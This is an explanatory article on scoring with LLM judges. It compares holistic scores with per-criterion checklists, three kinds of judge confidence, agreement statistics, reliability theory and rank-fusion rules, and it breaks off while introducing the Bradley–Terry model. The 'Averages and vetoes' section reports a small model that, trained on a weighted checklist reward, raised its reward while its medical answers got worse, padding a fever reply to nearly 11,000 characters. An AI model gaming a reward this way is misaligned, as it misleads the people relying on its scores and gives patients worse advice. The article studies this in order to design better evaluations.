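# Scoring with LLM judges: separate criteria and combined rankings compared with single scores and confidence

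## What an LLM judge does and what changes when its judgment is split up

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, prompted to assess another system's output. Developers use LLM judges to rank models, check products and supply the reward signal in training. Much of what language models write has no answer key, and using an LLM judge costs less than paying people to read it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with human experts on pairs of chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and the experts agreed on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

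An LLM judge can give one overall score, or it can answer a simple question about each of several criteria, and a program then combines the answers. Splitting up the judgment may not make an evaluation steadier or more accurate, and the judge's own confidence may not add anything to either method.

### One reply, graded twice

Suppose a customer tells a shop's support bot that a kettle bought 40 days ago has stopped working, and asks whether they can get a refund. The shop gives refunds for 30 days and repairs faulty goods free for a year. The bot politely replies that the 30-day refund period is over and links to the contact page, but doesn't mention the free repair.

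The developer shows the judge the message, the shop's policy and the reply, with the instruction "rate this 1 to 10". The judge returns a 7. The developer can't tell from this score why the reply didn't get a 4 or a 10. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues used is only a little more specific. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but leaves the weight of each quality up to the model. The model is instructed to give a short explanation and then a number from 1 to 10.

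Now the developer asks four yes/no questions instead, and gives each a weight for its importance.

| Question | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply state the refund period correctly? | yes | 2 |
| Does it tell the customer about the free repair? | no | 3 |
| Does it offer a next step? | yes | 1 |
| Is it polite? | yes | 1 |

The reply meets three of the four criteria, so it scores 0.75 if they count equally and 4 out of 7, or 0.57, with the weights. The developer can see what the reply is missing, but the score now depends on whoever chose the questions and weights.

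### Kinds of judgment

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one output at a time, as in the kettle example. In pairwise judging, it sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), reviewing earlier work, reports that pairwise verdicts agree better with human ones. However, pairwise judging takes more calls. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, and careful evaluators run each pair in both orders because judges tend to favour an output for its place in the prompt (position bias). That takes 240 calls per task, compared with 16 for pointwise scoring. Sorting methods that skip most of the pairs are risky because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. According to the same review, pairwise judges are more influenced by surface traits such as length and tone, while pointwise judges are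 more easily misled by text written to fool them.

A holistic judgment gives one number or label for overall quality, while a per-criterion judgment covers one stated property, such as "mentions the free repair". Educators make the same distinction between holistic and analytic rubrics, where a rubric is a written list of what the grader should look for. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source judging software that uses analytic rubrics by default. The answer on each criterion can be pass/fail or scalar, say 1 to 5, and the software also accepts unordered categories.

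These distinctions can be combined in different ways. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) asked for separate 1-to-5 scores on the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of a news summary, which is pointwise, per-criterion and scalar. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a judge that compares two responses on one criterion at a time; the preferences are then combined outside the model. A judge can therefore use both a checklist and pairwise comparison, though discussions of judges sometimes treat them as alternatives.

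Most of these forms date from 2023. Zheng and colleagues made the 1-to-10 score and the pairwise verdict standard with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Liu and colleagues did much the same for 1-to-5 ratings of text quality. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead split model-written biographies into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) split instructions into yes/no requirements, and *CheckEval* (2024) applied yes/no checklists to qualities such as coherence.

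### The decomposed method in four steps

1. Write the criteria. For Qin and colleagues, one subject expert wrote the questions for each instruction and another checked them. One of their instructions asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each opening with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, one of them whether every review is a single sentence long. A language model can also do the writing. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, had GPT-5.2 produce 12,920 criteria for 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, and then discarded 34.9% of them, including criteria that every system passed and criteria whose verdict changed between identical runs. In FActScore there is no list to write in advance, because the criteria are whatever claims the text makes.

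2. Ask about each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch send a separate call to the model for each one. Malaquias Junior and colleagues put the whole list in one call, which is cheaper, and collect a verdict per item. The argument for separate calls is the halo effect, which psychologists documented long ago in human raters: a good impression on one trait raises the marks for the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports both arrangements and treats separate calls as primary for this reason. It uses the word "holistic" for the single call, although that call still returns one verdict per criterion and no overall score.

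3. Turn the answers into a score or a ranking per criterion. A yes becomes 1 and a no becomes 0. If several systems have answered the same tasks, their pass rates on a criterion rank them on it, and pairwise verdicts can do so too. For scalar answers Liu and colleagues found that one digit often dominated and that many outputs tied, so they weighted each possible score $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ the model gave it: $\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$. A judge that puts 0.6 on a 3 and 0.4 on a 4 yields 3.4.

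4. Combine the criteria. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, uses the weighted share from the kettle example. With $y_r$ equal to 1 if the output meets criterion $r$, and $w_r$ as its weight, the task score is $\sum_r w_r y_r / \sum_r w_r$, and the final score is the plain average over tasks. Another route is rank fusion, which merges the rankings from step 3 and ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

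The formula for combining the answers also affects the score. Qin and colleagues pool all the questions in the benchmark and report the share answered yes. If one task has two criteria, both met, and another has eight, four of them met, the average over tasks is 0.75, but the pooled share is 6 out of 10, or 0.60, because the longer checklist counts for more. *DecompEval* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses no formula. Its model answers a yes/no question about each sentence of a text, then judges the whole text with those answers as input, so the combining step is still a holistic judgment.

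Each step is a separate choice, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. In *Prosa*, for example, Malaquias Junior and colleagues gave their judges a checklist under both methods. The judge either read it and returned a single number from 1 to 10, or answered every item. Both methods used written criteria, so the experiment does not test their value. Splitting the judgment and changing the answer format happened together, so their effects cannot be separated. The experiment also provides no evidence about rank fusion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) varied the design one piece at a time. It found that more detailed instructions made a judge more consistent across differently worded prompts, while the rating scale affected the reliability of the measurement, which is a different quantity. Such tests are uncommon, and *Same Judgement,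 Different Scores* (2026) observes that researchers rarely treat the numerical scale as a separate variable.

### Three things called confidence

A confidence score is a number for how sure the judge is of its verdict, and researchers use the term for at least three quantities. Suppose the judge is asked whether the kettle reply mentions the free repair, and it answers "no". Stated, or verbalized, confidence is the figure the judge gives when asked how sure it is, such as "90%". Token confidence is the model's probability for "no" as the next word, perhaps 0.98. Agreement across samples is how often the judge gives the same answer when the developer repeats the question with the model's usual randomness switched on. If it answers "no" eight times out of ten, agreement is 0.8. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) sorts the methods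 this way, following an earlier survey.

The three numbers can differ, and each has its own problems. Stated confidence takes almost no extra computation to get, but *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the earlier evidence on it as mixed, with the stated values useful on some factual questions but often too high and often clustered on round numbers.

Token confidence is not always available or informative. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, point out that many commercial models do not expose it, and that when the judge must answer in a structured format, the values cluster above 0.999, too close together to be useful. Token confidence also depends on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare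 question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. They tested small open models on factual questions, not judging tasks, but a judge's verdict is also a string of tokens after a prompt. Confidence is harder to correct for judges that reason at length before their verdict, because some of the standard corrections work only on a single output token, as Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibrating LLM Judges*.

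Measuring agreement across samples requires no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the compute needed. Radharapu and colleagues put the usual overhead at 10 to 20 times.

A judge's confidence is its estimate of how likely its grade is to be right, so it can give a reply a 3 with high confidence. Grades and confidence are easy to mix up because the same probabilities can serve as either. Ke and colleagues, for example, use the probability of "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as the quality score. A number is useful as confidence if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the verdicts marked 80% turn out to be right.

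### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement, or exact match, is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It runs high whenever one label is common. Suppose a judge and a human each pass about 82% of replies. If both handed out their labels at random at that rate, they would still agree about 70% of the time (0.82 × 0.82 for two passes, plus 0.18 × 0.18 for two fails). Cohen's kappa subtracts this. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

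$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If the two agree on 85% of replies, kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If passes and fails were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

Drops of this size occur in practice. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge the same research reports, the models agreed on 78.5% of criteria, for a kappa of 0.53. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and concluded that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They put chance agreement at about one third, for the three labels "A", "B" and "tie", but this does not fully account for the drop, since it would give a kappa of 0.78. Either chance agreement was much higher, or much of the gap comes from ties, which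 their raw figure leaves out.

Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement among any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

Rank correlation compares two orderings, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. Spearman's rho is calculated from the differences between each candidate's two ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of candidate pairs that the two orderings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two judges rank four systems and differ only in the order of the top two, rho is 0.80 and tau is 0.67. Longer rankings can correlate highly and still differ in many positions. Under holistic scoring, the three judges in *Prosa* had an average rho of 0.986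 over 16 systems, yet the two judges whose rankings differed most gave only 7 of the 16 the same rank, and the three did not agree on which system came first.

Test-retest reliability is how well a judge agrees with itself when it repeats the identical evaluation. The flip rate is the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the majority verdict, so the judge that answered "no" eight times out of ten has a flip rate of 20% on that question. The position flip rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the two outputs swap places.

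### Stability and validity

A judge can be perfectly stable across repeated runs and still have no validity, which is the degree to which its verdicts are right. For example, a pairwise judge that always picks the first answer repeats every verdict when it is rerun on the same pairs in the same order, and reverses every verdict when the answers are swapped. If a coin toss decided which answer came first, the judge is right on about half the pairs, and its kappa with the correct labels is 0.

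Real judges can show a milder form of this. Norman and colleagues found two that gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when repeated but still clearly favoured one position. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that worked examples in the prompt made GPT-4 more consistent, but warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) accordingly measures validity and robustness to bias separately, using accuracy, kappa and Spearman's rho for validity, and order-swap and length tests for bias.

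If a question has one right answer and the judge's verdict on it changes from run to run, some of those verdicts are wrong, so instability limits how accurate the judge can be. Removing the instability removes that limit, but the judge could still give the same wrong verdict every time.

A checklist can also leave out an important criterion, and repeated runs would not reveal the gap. Without the question about the free repair, the kettle reply would meet all three remaining criteria on every run, and very likely with every judge, even though the customer still would not know that the shop will repair the kettle for free. Min and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in FActScore. It measures the share of stated facts that are supported and does not account for omissions, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts.

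## Measurement theory: when several simple questions are steadier than one score

Examiners rarely base a mark on one question, and psychologists worked out the mathematical reasons for this more than a century ago. Their theory treats every score as a true value plus an error, and describes how the errors behave when a test adds up many answers. The theory also applies to an LLM judge working through a checklist if its assumptions hold, but several of those assumptions often don't.

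### What averaging removes

Suppose a judge answers k questions about one output. Each answer carries an error with variance s², and the errors on any two questions have correlation r. The variance of their sum is k variances of s² plus k(k − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

$$\frac{ks^2 + k(k-1)rs^2}{k^2} = \frac{s^2\,[1+(k-1)r]}{k}$$

| Questions | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
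|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s² | 1.00s² | 1.00s² |
| 5 | 0.20s² | 0.44s² | 0.68s² |
| 10 | 0.10s² | 0.37s² | 0.64s² |
| 100 | 0.01s² | 0.31s² | 0.60s² |

With r = 0.3, averaging ten questions reduces the variance only as much as averaging 2.7 independent ones would, and the variance never falls below rs² no matter how many questions are added. Averaging removes the noise specific to each question but not the noise the questions share. For example, a judge that mistakes a confident tone for competence will err in the same direction on most of the questions. A constant bias, such as a habit of passing borderline answers, has no variance, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

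The most direct measurements of r come from several judges answering one question, where the same arithmetic applies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items and taking the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding any number of similar judges would not raise that above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar reduction for ten open-weight judges, whose votes were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

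A checklist usually has one judge and many questions, so those figures don't carry over directly. Sunkavalli (2026) studied a closer case in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of 12 models marking student essays. The five sub-scores for an essay still correlated after a statistical model removed the effects of the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. This leftover correlation is the halo effect. Across six cheaper judges, its median fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when each sub-score was requested in a separate call. By the formula, this would cut the variance of a five-question average from 0.45s² to 0.33s². The conversion is rough because some of the leftover correlation may reflect real features of the essays. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes the same tendency in other tasks.

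### Reliability and the Spearman–Brown formula

Reliability, in this theory, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the outputs. If one question has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of k such questions together:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

A single question with a reliability of 0.3 is mostly noise, but ten such questions have a combined reliability of 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. This is the best theoretical argument for checklists, but it assumes that all the questions measure the same thing equally well and that their errors are unrelated. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of five LLM judges and treats the result as an upper bound, since judges from different providers aren't interchangeable. Checklist questions are often less alike than those judges. In the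 kettle example, politeness and the free repair have little to do with each other, so questions about them are not repeated measurements of one quality.

The two formulas are easy to confuse because they look alike. The r in the first is the correlation between errors, and a higher r makes combining questions less useful. The ρ in the second is estimated from the correlation between answers, on the assumption that this correlation comes entirely from the real quality of the output. The answers alone can't show whether they correlate because of real quality or shared errors. A judge with a strong halo effect gives highly correlated answers, so its estimated reliability is high even though some of that correlation is shared error.

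Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested this on short science answers built to contain a known subset of ten claims. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked which claims it found in each answer, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20, a relative of the Spearman–Brown formula for yes/no answers, gave a reliability of 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Random errors at the judge's own rates would have lowered the figure to about 0.470, but the judge's errors clustered, which raised it again. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers differed in quality. A checklist's reliability coefficient therefore depends on both the judge and the answers, so to evaluate the judge itself, a developer needs some correct verdicts for comparison.

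### Ten questions, or one question ten times

If a ten-item checklist is steadier than a single overall score, part of the gain may come from having ten judgments instead of one. A developer can also get ten judgments by asking for the overall score ten times and averaging the results. An experiment on decomposition itself therefore has to give both methods the same number of judgments, as well as matched prompts.

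Repeated scoring removes less of the variation than one might hope, though. Sunkavalli had every judge score 977 Brazilian essays three times and split the variance of the total scores into its sources. Differences in severity between judges made up 16.7% of the variance, judges' lasting disagreements about particular essays 14.3%, and changes between runs only 7.8%. Much of the variation between runs came from the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Nine of the twelve judges reached a conventional standard of self-consistency with one run, and the other three needed two.

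For a single judge, the lasting disagreements and the run-to-run changes together correspond to an r of about 0.65 between repeats. Averaging ten repeats would leave a variance of 0.68s², nearly all of it from the judge's lasting disagreement about that essay. Averaging ten different questions could do better, because the judge may make different errors on each one. If those errors correlated at r = 0.3, the remaining variance would be 0.37s², provided that each question is no noisier than the overall score. The theoretical case for decomposition depends on this correlation, which few evaluators measure.

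Neither method corrects for a judge's severity. Sunkavalli notes that replication makes a biased estimate more precise but leaves it biased. The most lenient and the harshest of Sunkavalli's twelve judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000, yet all twelve correlated about equally with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Two trained human raters scored four sets of English essays. On all but one set, even the best judge came no closer to one rater's score than the other rater did.

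### The cost of pass/fail

Everything so far applies to both yes/no and graded answers. But a yes/no answer loses information when the quality being judged comes in degrees, because a response that barely passes counts the same as an excellent one.

If the quality is normally distributed and the pass line is at the median, the pass/fail version correlates with the original at 2/√(2π), or about 0.80, a result derived in the textbook chapter *Artificial Dichotomization*. Its correlations with anything else shrink by the same factor. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give an example in which a correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.32, which is like discarding 36% of the sample when trying to detect the relationship. For any other pass line, the factor is h/√(pq), where p and q are the shares on each side and h is the height of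 the normal curve at the line. If 90% of outputs pass a criterion, the factor is less than 0.6.

In real data, splitting a variable in two can weaken a correlation more than the formula predicts. Morera, Dane'el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, correlated health literacy with skill at reading food labels in 612 people. Splitting health literacy into high and low cut the correlation from 0.30 to 0.14, while the formula predicts about 0.23. The relationship was curved, which probably explains the extra loss, since a two-way split can't follow a curve.

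Small samples can hide the loss. MacCallum and colleagues simulated a true correlation of 0.50 and found that splitting at the median raised the observed correlation in about 10% of samples of 50, compared with 0.6% of samples of 200. Someone who validates a judge on 50 outputs could therefore mistake luck for evidence that pass/fail works better.

None of this applies to a property that is either present or absent. The kettle reply either mentions the free repair or it doesn't, so a five-point scale would add nothing. Several yes/no questions with different standards can also form a scale together, such as "is the summary mostly accurate?" and "is every figure in it right?". But *CalibratedRubric* (2026) notes that one graded question with L levels can carry up to L − 1 times the information of a yes/no question, if the judge distinguishes between the levels. Whether it does has to be tested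 in experiments on the number of scale points.

Pass/fail scoring also affects stability. If the judge passes a given output with probability p on each run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% at the pass line, where p = 0.5, and 9.5% at p = 0.95. A checklist is therefore steady when most of its questions have clear answers, while a single overall pass/fail verdict is least steady for outputs of middling quality. With ten independent questions at p = 0.95, two runs will still differ on at least one question 63% of the time, but this usually changes the score by only a tenth.

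### Averages and vetoes

In an average, strengths can offset a fault. With equal weights, the kettle reply scored 0.75 even though it left out the free repair. If mentioning the repair were a veto criterion, that failure would set the score to 0.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this problem in a small model trained to maximise such a score, a weighted sum of criteria for medical answers. The model's score on that kind of checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria by physicians, which ask whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Even before training, deleting the key advice from an answer lowered the reward by less than a point, while naming one more medical item without analysing it raised the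 reward by about seven. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once did slightly better on this measure, recovering nearly 40%. Training exploits a scoring rule far more thoroughly than ordinary writing does, but the rule undervalues the key advice in both cases.

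Vetoes, however, compound the judge's mistakes. If each of ten criteria wrongly fails a perfect answer 5% of the time, independently, the answer passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An "all must pass" rule therefore rejects it about 40% of the time, while averaging would lower its expected score by only half a criterion out of ten. Shared errors help here, because the rejection rate would stay at 5% if all ten mistakes always occurred together.

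The direction of the errors also matters. Zhu's judge failed only 0.1% of the claims that were present, but passed 10.4% of those that were absent. With independent errors at those rates, an "all must pass" rule would reject about 1% of perfect answers and accept about a tenth of the answers with one claim missing. A single veto also loses the benefit of averaging, because the whole score is then only as repeatable as one verdict.

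In practice, evaluators combine strict pass/fail rules with partial credit. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, sets the score to 0 for failures such as recommending lilies, which are toxic to cats, to a cat owner. For everything else it ranks systems by weighted partial credit, on the grounds that a veto would give the same score for one miss as for twenty. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks, failing a "gate" gives a score of 0, and failing a "blocker" caps the score at a level fixed for the task. Four of the weaker models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so strict pass/fail scoring could hardly have distinguished them. Gates are safer in this benchmark than they would be with an LLM judge because executable tests decide nearly all of its criteria.

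### Weights, overlaps and gaps

Weights are a milder way to protect what matters. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that with equal weights a few minor points of style can outweigh factual correctness. For example, the kettle reply and a curt reply that mentions the repair and fails only on politeness both score 0.75 with equal weights. With the weights from the earlier table, the kettle reply scores 0.57 and the curt one 0.86. Unequal weights make the score slightly less steady, because it depends more heavily on fewer answers. If the errors are independent, those four weighted questions average out noise about as well as 3.3 equally weighted ones.

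There is evidence that refining the weights gains little. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. The share of response pairs ranked in the right order stayed between 71.3% and 73.3%. Their baseline already weighted each criterion from 1 to 5 for importance, so this doesn't show that equal weights would have done as well. Still, the small difference makes sense mathematically, because when good outputs tend to do well on most criteria, nearly any sensible weights produce a similar ranking. The weights matter mainly for outputs like the kettle reply, which do well on everything except the most important criterion.

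When criteria overlap, whatever they share counts more than once, even if nobody chose to give it extra weight. If "does the reply explain what the shop will do about the fault?" is added to the four kettle questions, a reply that leaves out the repair fails two questions out of five instead of one out of four, and its score drops from 0.75 to 0.60. Overlap also makes the answers correlate, which raises the reliability coefficient and makes the checklist look better than before. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found that even the least related pair of its five criteria correlated at 0.45, and concluded that the five criteria probably measured only two or three things. One criterion can also be a prerequisite for another. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that a plain weighted sum ignores prerequisites and so gives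 false credit, as when a reply gets a point for clear repair instructions that apply to the wrong product.

Missing criteria are harder to detect than overlapping ones. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) reports that when a checklist lacks criteria, the remaining ones still appear sound individually. Qian and colleagues had a language model write checklists for tasks where experts had already written their own. The model's lists covered between 41% and 57% of the experts' criteria, depending on the method and on which judge did the matching. Suppose quality is the sum of many equally important, unrelated properties and the checklist covers half of them. Its score can then correlate with quality at √0.5, or 0.71, at best, even with a perfect judge and unlimited repeats. Real properties tend to be correlated, so the loss is usually smaller, but no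 amount of averaging reduces it. A holistic judge has no such fixed ceiling because it can respond to a fault that isn't on the list, though it may not.

### Item response theory

The formulas above treat all questions as equally useful. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, drops that assumption. In its common two-parameter form, an output of quality θ passes criterion j with probability

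$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

The difficulty b is the quality at which an output has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a sets how sharply the criterion separates outputs above that level from those below it. Suppose a criterion has b = 0. If a = 2, an output of quality 1 passes 88% of the time and an output of quality −1 passes 12% of the time. If a = 0.5, they pass 62% and 38% of the time, so the verdict is much weaker evidence of quality. A criterion is most informative about outputs near its own difficulty. A developer learns almost nothing from asking "Is it polite?" about chatbots that are always polite, however accurately the judge answers. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this model to rubric criteria and notes that fixing every a at 1 gives the simpler Rasch model, in which criteria differ only in difficulty.

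The model assumes that one dominant quality underlies all the answers. It also assumes "local independence", meaning that once quality is known, the answer to one criterion doesn't help predict the answer to another. This is the r = 0 case of the first formula. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) tested local independence on five increasingly difficult criteria for retrieved documents. The raw answers had an average correlation of 0.60, which fell to 0.12 after the model accounted for quality. That is a good fit, but the model infers quality from the judge's own answers, so a halo effect that raised all five equally would count as quality and pass the test.

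Estimating two numbers per criterion also takes a lot of data. *CalibratedRubric* describes the estimates as poorly conditioned with about ten systems, a common number in model comparisons, and compares the fuller model with the simpler one before relying on the fuller one.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies the method to the judges, with differently worded prompts in place of exam questions. It treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that this measure of reliability, like KR-20, depends on how much the scored samples differ. The results give this objection some support. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, but most of them exceeded 0.7 on the other criteria for the same conversations. Since every judge fell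 short on the same criterion, the problem may well be the criterion or the samples.

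## The theory of combining rankings: the rules, a worked example and what is lost

A weighted average assumes that a point on one criterion is worth a known amount on every other. That assumption fails if a judge uses its scale differently from one criterion to the next. Some evaluators therefore keep only the ranking of the candidates on each criterion and combine those rankings. Mathematicians have studied how to combine rankings since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections, and their rules apply here if each criterion's ranking counts as one ballot.

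### Scores on different scales

Suppose a judge scores two systems from 1 to 10 on three criteria. System A gets 9, 4.1 and 4.0, and system B gets 3, 4.3 and 4.2. A has the higher mean, 5.7 to 3.8, but B scores higher on two of the three criteria. A leads by 6 points on the first criterion and trails by 0.2 on each of the others, so B would have the higher mean only if we divided the first criterion's scores by more than 15.

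Whether A deserves to win depends on where the 6-point gap comes from. If the first criterion is factual accuracy, and A's answers are mostly right while B's are mostly wrong, the size of the gap matters and a ranking would discard it. The gap is an artefact of the judge's scoring if the judge spreads its marks widely on that criterion but gives nearly everything a 4 on the other two. A developer can test for this by planting faults in good answers and having the judge score them. If a serious fault lowers the score by six points on one criterion and a fifth of a point on another, the gaps aren't comparable.

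A judge's mistakes shrink the gaps between systems' pass rates by different amounts on different criteria, even though all pass rates run from 0% to 100%. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the outputs that meet a criterion and 20% of those that don't. A system with a true pass rate of t then gets a measured rate of 0.2 + 0.7t, so the gap between any two systems shrinks to 70% of its true size. On a harder criterion, where the judge passes 65% and 35%, gaps shrink to 30%. The order of the systems on each criterion stays the same.

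Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, proved the general result that yes/no verdicts alone don't reveal the true pass rates, however many verdicts are collected. They do reveal the true ranking if the judge's error rates are the same for every system and it doesn't tend to reverse the labels. A judge that favours its own outputs breaks the first condition. The ranking can then still be recovered with two judges and at least four systems, provided that each judge's error rates are the same for every system except itself.

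The result doesn't extend to scales with three or more levels. Suppose a judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 20%, 60% and 20% of system X's answers, and to 40%, 20% and 40% of system Y's. If the judge's only mistake is giving a 2 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 1, X's true mean is 1.95 and Y's is 1.90. If its only mistake is instead giving a 2 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 3, X's true mean is 2.05 and Y's is 2.10. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, but the correct rankings are opposite. Converting the scores to ranks can't fix this, because the ranks come from the same scores.

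### Getting a ranking from yes/no answers

A yes/no question about a single output splits the candidates into two groups, with ties inside each group. If seven of ten replies pass, 24 of the 45 possible pairs are ties. A useful ranking therefore needs pass rates over many prompts, scalar scores or direct comparisons between outputs. For example, the kettle question about the free repair can't be used to rank ten support bots on one conversation, but it can be used to rank them by pass rate if each bot answers several hundred customers with faulty goods.

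### Five rules

In the formulas below, m candidates are ranked on each of several criteria, and $r_c(x)$ is the rank of candidate x on criterion c, with 1 for the best.

The simplest rule averages the positions. It gives the same order as the Borda count, which awards m points for first place, m − 1 for second and so on down to 1:

$$\text{Borda}(x) = \sum_c \left(m + 1 - r_c(x)\right)$$

Jean-Charles de Borda presented the rule to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. *On elections by ballot* gives an example with 21 electors in which candidate A gets the most first-place votes, eight, but the other 13 electors all put A last. A gets 37 points, B gets 42 and C gets 47. Borda made the steps between places equal because a ballot that reads A, B, C gives no reason to put B closer to A than to C. He proved that a candidate's points equal the number of one-to-one comparisons it wins across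 all the ballots, plus a constant.

Reciprocal rank fusion makes the steps smaller further down the list:

$$\text{RRF}(x) = \sum_c \frac{1}{k + r_c(x)}$$

Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher devised reciprocal rank fusion to merge the results of search engines, whose raw scores they regarded as arbitrary (*Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, 2009). The constant k limits how much a single unusual first-place ranking can affect the merged list. They set k to 60 after a pilot that merged 30 configurations of one search engine. On a standard measure of search quality, the merged list scored 0.2145 with k = 60, 0.2072 with k = 0 and 0.2098 with k = 500, compared with 0.2016 for the best single configuration. They concluded that the exact value wasn't critical, at least for merging search results.

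Copeland's method counts opponents beaten. Candidate x beats y if x ranks higher on more criteria than y does, and a draw counts as half a win:

$$\text{Copeland}(x) = \#\{y : x \text{ beats } y\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{y : x \text{ draws with } y\}$$

Electowiki's *Copeland's method* traces the rule to a 1951 seminar paper by A. H. Copeland at the University of Michigan. The rule often produces ties. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win.

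Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the ones it combines. If $d(\tau, r_c)$ is the number of candidate pairs that ranking τ and criterion c put in opposite orders, the result is

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_c d(\tau, r_c)$$

The distance is closely related to Kendall's tau, which counts the same pairs. Kemeny (1959), in *Mathematics without Numbers*, introduced the approach but left open whether to add up the distances or their squares. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, supported using the plain distances by showing that they give the only rule with three properties. The rule treats all candidates alike. If two separate sets of criteria give the same combined ranking, so does the pooled set. The rule never puts a candidate directly above one that beats it on most criteria.

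Kemeny's rule is impractical to apply by checking every possible order when there are sixteen systems, because they have about 21 trillion orders. The rule can also return several equally good rankings (Muravyov, 2013), and these may differ a great deal. For example, if two criteria give the order ABC, two give BCA and one gives CAB, then ABC and BCA tie for best, even though A is first in one and last in the other.

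The Bradley–Terry model estimates a strength s for each candidate from the results of comparisons. The probability that i beats j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

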